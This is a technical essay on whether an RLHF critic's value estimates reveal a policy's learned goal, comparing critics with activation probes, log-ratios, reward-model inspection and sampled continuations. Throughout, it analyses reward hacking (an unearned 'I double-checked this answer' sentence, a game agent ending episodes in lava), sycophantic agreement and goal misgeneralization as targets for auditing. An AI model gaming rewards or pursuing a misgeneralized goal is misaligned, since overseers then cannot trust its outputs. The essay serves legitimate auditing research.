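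There are good reasons to think an RLHF critic's per-token estimates were more accurate than those of a critic trained on math problems. Replies were usually much shorter, which left less room for errors to grow. The reward also depended more on surface qualities such as rudeness and flattery, which take little computation to detect, whereas recognizing that "the only solution is x = 0" is a mistake takes some mathematics. A critic copied from a reward model would already have features for such surface qualities. Reward-model scores are also graded, so two continuations of the same polite opening may score 1.8 and 2.1, which gives the critic more information about the opening than scores of 0 and 1 would.

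Liu and colleagues' experiments give this only mixed support. Choosing each next token by the critic's value alone improved results on the sentiment task, where the reward depended on tone, so that critic's token-level rankings contained usable information. But it worsened results on the chatbot task, where the reward was based on human preferences.

Other differences would have made RLHF critics less accurate. Many started from a copy of the reward model's weights and trained with λ = 0.95, and they had to predict KL penalties as well as scores. Critic size made little difference in the mathematics tests, but none of those tests paired a critic with a policy 29 times its size, as InstructGPT did for its largest policy.

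Overall fit would be an even less reliable guide for these critics. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If it added 3 to every score for one prompt, its predictions about which answer people prefer would not change. Scores can therefore differ between prompts for no meaningful reason, and a critic that learned these offsets could explain much of the variance without distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

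Anyone who still has the critic, policy and reward model from an RLHF run could settle much of this. They would sample continuations before and after the tokens where the critic's value jumped most, score them with the reward model, subtract the KL penalties, and check whether the average result jumped too. They would also need to test some tokens where the critic's value barely changed, because the sin²x example shows that a critic can miss the most important step in a response. For summaries of about 50 tokens, sampling a few hundred continuations from each prefix would take modest compute.

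## Whether the critic described the policy's goal

Even if a critic's value estimates were exactly right at every token, they would still be forecasts of the reward that developers chose, and a policy can earn that reward while pursuing something else. How much a reader could infer from them about the policy's goal depends on how closely training links the two networks, and on how each behaves on prompts unlike the ones it trained on.

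### Shared and separate networks

Many RLHF systems, including OpenAI's summarisation models and InstructGPT, gave the critic its own network. Other developers attached a value head, a small final layer that outputs one number, to the policy's network. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a frequent choice for PPO, and the paper's own RLHF method does the same.

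When the policy and critic share a network, as in the game agent that Hilton and colleagues studied, the policy is more likely to be able to use what the critic has learned. If detecting flattery helps to predict the score, training the value head pushes the shared layers to represent flattery, and the policy can then use that feature.

But each output layer has its own weights. Suppose the last shared layer has a feature t, which is 1 if a reply is true, and a feature g, which is 1 if it agrees with the user. The value head computes a·t + b·g. If every true reply in training agrees with the user and every false one disagrees, then t and g are always equal in training, and the data determine only the sum a + b. The value head could end up with weights of 0.9 on truth and 0.1 on agreement while the policy's output layer relies almost entirely on agreement, and the difference would not show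 up on any training example.

Separate networks have more room to diverge. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, with shared and with separate networks. They then measured how much information the internal representations carried about several things. The figures show the change from the shared network:

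| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but predicting its future reward requires knowing how many parts are left. The most compact representation for predicting reward doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action.

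These were small networks trained from scratch on games. A language model's policy and critic usually come from the same pretrained model, so they probably have much more in common.

### How the critic's errors reach the policy

The critic affects the policy through the advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the GAE advantage as a weighted sum of one-step advantages. Without discounting, it is

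Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At λ = 1, each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves Aₜ = G − V(sₜ). The policy update multiplies this by the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. Averaged over the tokens the policy might choose, the critic's contribution is

−V(sₜ) × Σ ∇π(a | sₜ) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The critic could output any number at all for the prefix without changing the expected update.

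Below 1, the later values no longer cancel. If e(s) is the critic's error at prefix s, the error in the advantage is

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) × [e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

The first term is harmless for the same reason as before. The rest depends on which token the policy chose, because different tokens lead to different later prefixes. Suppose the critic is right until a compliment appears and then overestimates every later prefix by 0.5. With m tokens still to come, the compliment gets an undeserved advantage of 0.5 × (1 − λᵐ):

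| Tokens still to come | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Until training corrected the critic's error, the policy would learn to give compliments that the reward model had never rewarded. Schulman and colleagues warn that this kind of bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

Even at λ = 1, the critic can influence where training ends up, because each random update changes what the policy tries next. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a simple learner three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that differed by 1 but made the updates equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best option, while some runs with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7. A low baseline makes a mediocre choice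 look better than expected, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat it. The learner used a different update rule from PPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much this mattered in RLHF.

Garcin and colleagues found another indirect effect. Their separate actors carried more information about value than shared networks did, although they were not trained to predict it. The critic's influence on the updates seems to have led the actors into situations that contained more information about value. They did not extract a larger share of the value information in what they saw.

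The critic helps to shape the policy, but that doesn't mean it describes the resulting policy's goal. An early error in the critic could teach the policy a habit that remains after the error disappears. The policy can even learn to do the opposite of what the critic rates highly. In the experiments behind VC-PPO, the copied critic gave higher values to longer text, yet its errors taught the policy to write shorter responses.

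### An actor and a critic that learned different things

In reply to the heroin objection, Herd argued that the critic determines what the actor does, apart from generalization errors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how large those errors can be. The researchers trained PPO agents on CoinRun, the game in which Hilton and colleagues had studied a value function. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

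Langosco and colleagues then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Like the actor, the critic had learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the reward.

The actor and critic had learned to rely on different things, however, even though they shared most of their layers. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value peaked just before the agent reached the wall. If the agent had been seeking the states that the critic valued most, it would have stayed there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

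Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having its own goal of reaching the wall, which may be too strong. Training episodes ended at the coin, so training included no images from the far side of the wall, and the critic may have assigned lower values there simply because the images were unfamiliar. Either way, its highest values did not show where the agent was heading.

A perfect critic would not have shown this either. When the coin is off the agent's route, the agent earns nothing, so the true value is about zero along the whole route, including at the wall. Accurate values would therefore have shown that this policy was going to miss the coin, but not what it was doing instead. The real critic's high values at the end of the level were badly wrong about the reward, but they were a better clue to the policy's behaviour because the critic had learned a similar mistake. Making a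 critic more accurate can make it less informative about a policy's goal.

Most later work on this problem has tested policies rather than critics. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object and then a different one. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even when those features were no longer related to the reward. Language models also go through several stages of training, so a policy may keep goals from a stage whose rewards its latest critic was never trained to predict.

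In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a critic in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They took 3,483 moments just before an agent collected its first diamond, and edited each one to remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both. In 95.6% of cases, the critic gave the unedited version the highest value. It had evidently learned that a diamond is valuable only if the agent can mine it.

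This shows that a critic can contain detailed information about how to earn reward, but it doesn't show how strongly the policy pursues diamonds. The agent collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. Nobody appears to have published a comparison like Langosco and colleagues' for a language model and its critic.

### True answers and agreeable answers

Suppose that whenever users in the RLHF data state a belief, the belief is correct. A reply that confirms it is both true and agreeable, and the reward model gives it a high score. A policy that aims at truth and one that aims at agreement would do equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if the training environment leaves it ambiguous which of two goals is right, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in other environments.

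A new user now writes, "I'm sure Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right?" The critic and the policy have each had to generalise from the same ambiguous data, and there are four possible results:

| Reply with the higher value | Reply the policy usually writes | What an auditor who read only the critic might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it's Canberra" | "No, it's Canberra" | The policy aims at truth (right about its behaviour here) |
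| "No, it's Canberra" | "Yes, you're right" | The policy aims at truth (wrong) |
| "Yes, you're right" | "No, it's Canberra" | The policy aims at agreement (wrong) |
| "Yes, you're right" | "Yes, you're right" | The policy aims at agreement (right about its behaviour here) |

To find out which row applies, the auditor has to see what the policy writes. Even the policy's reply doesn't settle its goal, because a policy that says "Yes" might not know the capital of Australia. A better test, which doesn't require a critic, is to ask the question again without the user's opinion. If the policy then answers "Canberra", its earlier reply depended on what the user believed.

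An accurate critic could add information, but that information would depend on the reward model, which also has to generalise to the new prompt. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to "No, it's Canberra" and 0.2 to "Yes, you're right", and the policy produces the "Yes" reply 95% of the time. Ignoring KL penalties, the value at the prompt is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.24. The value would fall to 0.2 after "Yes" and rise to 1.0 after "No". The auditor would learn that the policy usually chooses the reply with the lower reward, which is evidence that it isn't simply pursuing the reward.

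If the reward model scored "Yes" higher, an accurate critic would too. The auditor would then know only that agreement earns a higher reward on this prompt, which they could also learn by scoring the two replies with the reward model.

### What value estimates show under reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. An accurate critic predicts that reward, so it rates the exploit highly. It would have done the same for the run-together words in the failed summarisation runs by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues.

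A search for jumps in value might still find an exploit, but it would work best early in training. Suppose a reward model gives an ordinary reply 1 point and a reply containing "I double-checked this answer" 3 points, whether or not the policy checked anything. If the policy includes the sentence in a fraction q of its replies, the value at the prompt is 1 + 2q. Once the sentence is there, the value is 3, so it has risen by 2 × (1 − q):

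| Replies with the sentence | Value at the prompt | Rise by the end of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 2.98 | 0.02 |

Once the policy has fully adopted the exploit, the jump almost vanishes, because the critic's value estimate at the prompt already accounts for the sentence. A developer who kept only the final critic could easily miss the jump, so critics saved earlier in training would be more useful.

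As with "wonderful" in the poem example, even a large jump wouldn't explain why the policy scores well from there. An auditor would need other evidence that the sentence doesn't make replies better before calling it an exploit.

Naderi and colleagues give an example from the game Crafter of how a critic's values can help explain an exploit. Their agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, lost 0.1 for every point of health it lost and gained 0.1 for every point it recovered. Falling into lava ended the game without a penalty, and 69% of 10,000 episodes ended that way. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's value was negative 72% of the time, and the agent was low on food, water or energy in 99% of cases.

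The researchers think that once few achievements remained, the agent would lose more in health by carrying on than it could expect to gain, so ending the game at zero was better. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped doing this and got better at the two hardest achievements.

The negative values fit this explanation but are weaker evidence than the new training run. Values stayed close to zero for much of the later game, so slightly negative ones may also have been common when the agent kept playing. If the agent was certain to step into the lava, the true value was exactly zero, so a negative forecast was either an error or reflected some chance that the agent would keep playing. A developer could also have found the flaw from the rules alone, because with later rewards discounted, the penalty for losing a point of health always outweighs the reward for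 recovering it.

### Disagreement as a warning

Supporters of the critic can reasonably reply to much of this that an auditor could look for places where the critic and the policy disagree, rather than treat the critic as a description of the policy. If both fit the training data but disagree on a new prompt, training probably left something undecided there, and the policy's behaviour on similar prompts is worth testing.

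In RLHF, it is possible to measure this disagreement at every token. Brown and colleagues use a known relationship between the values and the token probabilities of a policy that makes the best possible trade-off between score and KL penalty. For any token before the closing one, it implies

β × log-ratio of the token = V(after the token) − V(before it)

So the policy should have made a token more likely, relative to the reference model, exactly to the extent that the token raises the value. The difference between the two sides is the one-step advantage. This advantage was 0.20 for "wonderful" in the poem example, so by the critic's estimate the policy had not moved far enough towards the word. In the Sydney example, the two sides would have opposite signs if RLHF had made "Yes" more likely even though "Yes" lowers the value.

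A gap can also appear because the policy has not finished training or because the critic is wrong. The standard critic in Wang and colleagues' tests got the direction of change right only about half the time, so it would disagree with even a perfectly trained policy about as often as it agreed, which would make its warnings too frequent to be useful. The method needs a critic that is accurate enough on familiar prompts for a large gap on a new one to stand out. Nobody appears to have tested whether such gaps predict bad behaviour.

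Agreement between the actor and the critic would not be reassuring either. In CoinRun, both ignored the coin, so comparing them would not have exposed the most important failure. Under reward hacking, they agree because both learned from the same faulty reward.

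## What can replace the critic's reading, and at what cost

Reading a critic takes a single pass over the text, but training one takes much more compute and memory, so the ease of reading it doesn't make the critic uniquely efficient overall. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the GPU memory for the critic and its optimizer at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. Each training step also needs one pass to compute the critic's values, then a forward and backward pass to update it.

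Reading the critic therefore takes almost no extra compute for a developer who already needed one for PPO. A developer who uses GRPO would have to train a critic just to read it. They could wait until the run is over and train the critic on the frozen policy, as Shan and colleagues did, but they would still have to fine-tune a second large network.

The main substitutes are the policy's activations, its token probabilities, the reward model and sampled continuations.

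### A value direction inside the policy

A policy that abandons a failing calculation and starts again may already compute something like a value. In an early search for this kind of information, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns* (2024) trained probes on the activations of fine-tuned language models to estimate the feedback used in training, and compared the estimates with the real feedback.

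In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They built it from 300 synthetic conversations in which the assistant plays a guessing game. The assistant has to rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. Once the assistant works out the criterion, it succeeds at the first attempt from then on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's turns, so the researchers could control when the assistant worked out the criterion.

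Suppose the first rewrite after the discovery is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Once the dash is on the page, the assistant has earned its +1. The researchers took the model's activations h on either side of that point and calculated

v = average over conversations of [ mean h after the dash − mean h before it ]

with whatever met the criterion taking the place of the dash in other conversations. The reading for a token is the cosine of the angle between its activations and v. Building v took no gradient training, and reading it takes one pass of the policy over the text.

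On 25 criteria not used to build v, the readings separated tokens after the turning point from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95 in the best layers. AUROC is the chance that a random "after" token gets a higher reading than a random "before" token, so guessing would score 0.5. This test can't rule out that the readings only track position, because the "after" tokens also come later in the paragraph.

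Other tests make it unlikely that the direction only tracks position. When Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems, the reading fell where the model wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and changed its approach. On 225 programming problems, the reading was higher on average for correct code than for damaged versions of it.

In the programming test, the direction seems to have responded more to how orderly the code looked than to whether it would work. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled a program's lines (1.05 standard deviations) or replaced its variable names with single letters (0.69), even though renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. The difference was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors.

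Jiang and colleagues also steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it wrote. Steering towards high value made it backtrack less, express more confidence in its answers and write shorter code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value made it backtrack more and fill its code with rambling explanations. The model therefore uses this direction, or something close to it, to determine whether it carries on or backtracks, which editing a separate critic could not have shown.

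### Confidence and preference

The most relevant experiment for learned objectives used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They put each word on the list in the assistant's reply and checked which got the highest value reading. The preferred word came top in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

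Training raised the value of the behaviour it rewarded, although value was not part of the training objective. The change is clear over many trials, but in a single trial the reading would still have pointed to the wrong word almost two times out of three. In ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, the reading rose about 25 times as much as it did for control words. The trained preference also affected unrelated work. When the researchers asked the models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, much as they did under steering.

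However, the researchers caution that the direction appears to track confidence in the assistant's current course rather than how desirable a word is. The reading did not rise for preferred words in the user's message, and steering the model towards high value on one of the user's options did not make it choose that option more often. In the Sydney example, a high reading on "Yes, you're right" could mean that the policy aims at agreement, or only that it is confident Sydney is the capital.

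The direction can still reveal patterns that nobody chose in advance. Jiang and colleagues took the reading just before the model's reply to each of 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The highest readings came from requests to extract a fact in a fixed format. The lowest came from open-ended or politically sensitive prompts, including questions about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The base model did not show these patterns, so they probably came from post-training. A developer could have run the same search with a saved critic.

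Nearly all of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. A critic had a defined target, the KL-shaped return, so anyone with the policy and the reward could check its accuracy. But the value direction has no units, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's "belief about the current value" isn't precisely defined.

### A linear probe that predicts reward

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict an exact target, the average reward a policy earns on a prompt. Their method, POISE, uses the probe's prediction instead of a critic's as the baseline during training.

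The probe is a linear regression. For a 4-billion-parameter policy it has 5,123 inputs, all of which training already computes: one layer's activations averaged over the end of the prompt, the same layer's activations averaged over the end of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the probe predicts the baseline for each response from the other one. If it used a response's own activations, the baseline would depend on the tokens being evaluated, which would bias the update.

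Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic based on the same model as the policy. They used four policies, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and five datasets covering mathematics, programming, tool use and instruction following. The probe's predictions correlated better with the policy's average reward than the critic's did in 18 of the 20 combinations. With Qwen3-4B, the correlations were 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic on one mathematics dataset, and 0.61 and 0.06 on programming.

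The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. The probe saw a full response as well as the prompt, while the critic saw only the prompt. In a separate test on mathematics, a probe that used only the prompt's activations had a correlation of 0.57, so much of the advantage probably came from seeing a response. The probe and the critic also each learned from 4,096 examples, which is plenty for a linear regression but not much for fine-tuning a language model.

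In full training runs, POISE also did slightly better than PPO with a token-level critic, averaging 58.1 against 57.2 over 17 benchmarks with Qwen3-4B. That supports POISE as a training method. But its probe produces only one number per prompt, even though it uses the reasoning, because its target is the average reward over all responses to the prompt, which GRPO's group average already estimates. Neither can show a developer the word at which the expected reward jumped.

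Choi and colleagues leave a token-level probe to future work, but a study they describe gives some reason to expect that one could work. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) identified neurons whose activity predicts a state's value, and others whose activity encodes the step-by-step error in that prediction, which is equivalent to the one-step advantage. However, a token-level probe would need training targets at many prefixes. Sampling them takes a lot of compute, and training on each response's final outcome instead might flatten the probe's values as it does a critic's.

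POISE has also only been shown to work with verifiable rewards. Whether a probe could predict graded scores, such as those from a reward model, is still open.

### What the policy's own probabilities reveal

Brown and colleagues' formula for comparing a policy with its critic also offers a way to do without the critic. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula for individual tokens.

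At prefix s, let Q(s, a) be the reward on token a plus the value of the prefix it leads to, leaving out the KL penalty on the token itself. Assume that the policy will choose optimally from then on. At s, it should choose its probabilities π to maximise

Σ π(a) × [ Q(s, a) − β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) ]

where π_ref is the reference model. Now define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

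β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π\*, and the value of the prefix is V(s) = β ln Z. Taking logarithms of the definition of π\* then gives

β ln(π\*(a) / π_ref(a)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage before its own KL penalty, so for a fully optimised policy we can calculate it from two sets of token probabilities. (After the penalty, every advantage is zero at the optimum. If a token still had a positive advantage, it would be worth making it more likely.)

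Suppose a reply has begun "What a", β is 0.1 and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Reference probability | Value after it | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio | Value after minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 20% | 0.80 | 73.2% | +0.13 | 0.80 − 0.67 |
| decent | 50% | 0.60 | 24.8% | −0.07 | 0.60 − 0.67 |
| dull | 30% | 0.40 | 2.0% | −0.27 | 0.40 − 0.67 |

The policy makes "wonderful" 3.66 times as likely as the reference model does. The logarithm of 3.66 is 1.30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.13, which is how much the word raises the value.

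### Changes without levels

The log-ratios show how much each word changes the value, but not what the value is. If we added 5 to all three values in the table, the optimal probabilities would stay the same, because Z would grow by the same factor as every term in it. The policy's probabilities therefore can't show whether the expected reward on a prompt is high or low, or how text written by someone else changes it. A critic's estimate of expected reward could fall after an angry message from a user, but the formula covers only tokens that the policy chose.

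With a fully optimised policy, one scored reply would be enough to fill in the levels. Adding up the formula from a prefix to the end of the reply gives

V(s) = final score − β × (sum of the remaining log-ratios)

This holds for every continuation, so all of them would have the same KL-shaped return. Developers can therefore check how far a real policy is from the optimum by sampling several replies to one prompt, subtracting each reply's KL penalties from its score and comparing the results. If the results differ widely, the log-ratios are not reliable measures of advantage. Similar results are less informative, since a policy that always wrote nearly the same reply would also produce them.

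The formula works poorly early in training because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero even when some tokens are better than others. Later, a token's log-ratio depends on its advantage, but also on how often the token came up in training and how far PPO's limits allowed its probability to move.

Without a KL penalty, which many runs with verifiable rewards leave out, the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference model still shows where training changed the policy, but it no longer measures what each change was worth. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the highest-value token. When training raises the probability of "wonderful" to 1, its log-ratio would be 1.6 if the reference model gave it 20% and 4.6 if the reference model gave it 1%, even when the word is worth the same in both cases.

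Once nearly every reply shows a learned habit, comparison with the reference model can reveal it more clearly than a critic can. In the "I double-checked this answer" example, the rise in the critic's value shrank to 0.02 once 99% of replies contained the sentence. If the reference model wrote it in 5% of replies, the sentence's log-ratio would be ln(0.99/0.05), or about 3.0, so a developer with only the final policy and the reference model could still see that training had made the sentence far more common.

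### How well log-ratios work in practice

Rafailov and colleagues tried the method on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had been offered a 38k salary for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to say 250k and "management position", then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, and the colours changed little elsewhere.

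The PPO critics tested on mathematics mostly lacked this kind of local signal. But this is a single example, and an easy case, because DPO fits the policy's log-ratios to the preference data directly, whereas a PPO policy only approaches the formula as it nears the optimum.

The same paper shows that searching for the most likely text under an optimal policy is equivalent to searching with the optimal value function. In a test on 256 posts, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step improved the model's win rate by 10–15%, about as much as other researchers had reported for search guided by a value function. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The policy's probabilities therefore already contained some of what a critic contributes to a search.

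But log-ratios depend heavily on exact wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used six language models to build two kinds of reward model from the same preference data. One kind scored a reply with an ordinary output layer, the other with the reply's log-ratio. The log-ratio version was usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated replies, though it did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from its training data. They show that raising the log-ratio of one reply may not raise that of another reply with the same meaning, and can even lower it. A high log-ratio on "wonderful" may therefore show that the policy favours that word without showing whether it also favours "superb".

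However, log-ratios can contain information that never shows up in the policy's behaviour. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log-ratios distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, yet the model never produced a correct route. This is possible because a log-ratio measures relative change. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, but the model will still almost never produce that answer.

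This sensitivity causes problems when a developer ranks the whole vocabulary, because junk tokens that neither model would ever write fill the top of the list. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, suggest multiplying each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For "wonderful" in the table, this gives 0.466 × 1.30 = 0.60, while a token that rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost zero. They tested several measures on a model they had fine-tuned to favour ten words related to authority, and this one was best at finding those words.

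The weighting would also hide the correct routes in the Hamiltonian experiment. A developer looking for common habits should use the weighted version, while one looking for rare but dangerous behaviour should use the raw log-ratios and accept some junk. Reading only text that the policy wrote avoids most of it.

Replacing the critic's reading takes one pass of the policy and one of the reference model over each text, with no further training. Training runs with a KL penalty already compute both models' probabilities. Outside researchers can sometimes compute them too. For example, the OLMo 3 release includes the checkpoint from just before the reinforcement learning stage, which can serve as the reference model.

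### Examining the reward model directly

Anyone who wants to know what training rewarded can examine the reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

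Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the other put "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-ranked entries included many slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appeared mainly in rejected answers in the training data.

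This method can find problems that nobody thought to test for, as can a search for jumps in a critic's value. It also showed that most of the models gave higher scores to more common words on both positive and negative questions, which is hard to justify as a human preference.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues first tried reading the next-word probabilities of fine-tuned language models. Common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the results, though they note that a different prompt might have helped. Comparing the probabilities with those of a reference model should remove much of this effect, since both models favour common words.

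Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained model it was built on, not from the annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models based on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference appeared even when they trained both kinds on the same preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models. A developer could find such preferences by testing the reward model, but not by reading only the annotators' comparisons.

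The method gives a score for each token only because each token is a complete answer. A reward model's outputs partway through a longer reply aren't scores, so to see how much one word matters, a developer would have to replace it in the finished reply and score both versions. Testing one replacement for every word in a 1,000-word reply would take about 1,000 passes, while a critic needs only one.

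Even then, the result describes the reward rather than the policy. Runs with verifiable rewards also have no reward model to examine. The developer can read the program that checks the answers and may find a loophole, but a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise contains no information about the steps leading to the answer.

### Sampling continuations

Monte Carlo estimates are the only substitute that measures the same quantity as the critic, and they are correct on average even with a single continuation. Unlike a critic, this method also produces text the developer can read.

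Kazemnejad and colleagues report generation speeds of up to 5,000 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. At that speed, generating 100 continuations of 500 tokens from one prefix, as in the earlier estimate, takes about 10 seconds. Comparing the values before and after one suspicious word then takes about 20 seconds, and estimating the value at every prefix of a 1,000-token reply takes almost three hours.

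A developer looking for one large, lasting change in value can find it without evaluating every prefix. They can estimate the value at the start, middle and end of the reply, see which half contains the change, and keep halving that stretch. For a 1,000-token reply, this takes about a dozen prefixes and about two minutes. It would miss a rise that a later fall cancelled out, and it is still far too slow for searching thousands of replies.

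Sampling continuations to estimate value can take less training time overall than using a critic. VinePPO, which samples this way, took up to twice as long per iteration as PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But it learned more from each iteration, and reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. A developer who trained this way could save the value estimates for each step of every training response. This record would be more accurate than the critic's and require almost no extra computation.

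Sampling requires restarting from the middle. For plain text, this only means giving the policy the same words again. Restarting an agent that has changed files or bought something also requires restoring its environment, and nobody can replay a conversation with a real user from the middle. A critic doesn't need to restart anything because it needs only the text.

### The costs side by side

Developers can combine these methods, using the ones that need little compute to decide where to sample. After a critic-free run with a KL penalty, they could sort the tokens in a large batch of replies by log-ratio and read those with the highest values. They could then replace suspicious phrases, score the edited replies with the reward model, and sample continuations around the few phrases that still looked odd. This would find many of the habits that training had strengthened. It would miss places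 where the expected reward changes sharply but training barely changed the policy's choices, which an accurate critic would have shown.

In the table, the times for sampling assume a 7-billion-parameter policy and 100 continuations of 500 tokens per prefix.

| Method | What it reads | Per token? | Extra training | Cost per reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Expected KL-shaped return | Yes | None if PPO already trained one; otherwise a second large network (112 GB of GPU memory for 7 billion parameters) | One pass over the text | Often wrong about which tokens matter |
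| Activations: value direction | Confidence in the current course | Yes | None, but needs example conversations | One pass of the policy | Confidence is not the same as preference |
| Activations: POISE probe | Average reward on a prompt | No | A linear regression on scored responses | One pass over the prompt and a response | Can't locate a change within a reply |
| Token probabilities | How far training moved each choice | Yes | None | One pass each of the policy and reference model | Measures advantage only near the optimum and with a KL penalty; gives no levels |
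| Reward model | What training rewarded | Only by editing finished replies | None in RLHF | One pass per version of a reply | Contains nothing about the current policy; doesn't exist for verifiable rewards |
| Sampled continuations | Expected return from a chosen prefix | Yes, one prefix at a time | None | About 10 seconds per prefix | Too slow for searching many replies |
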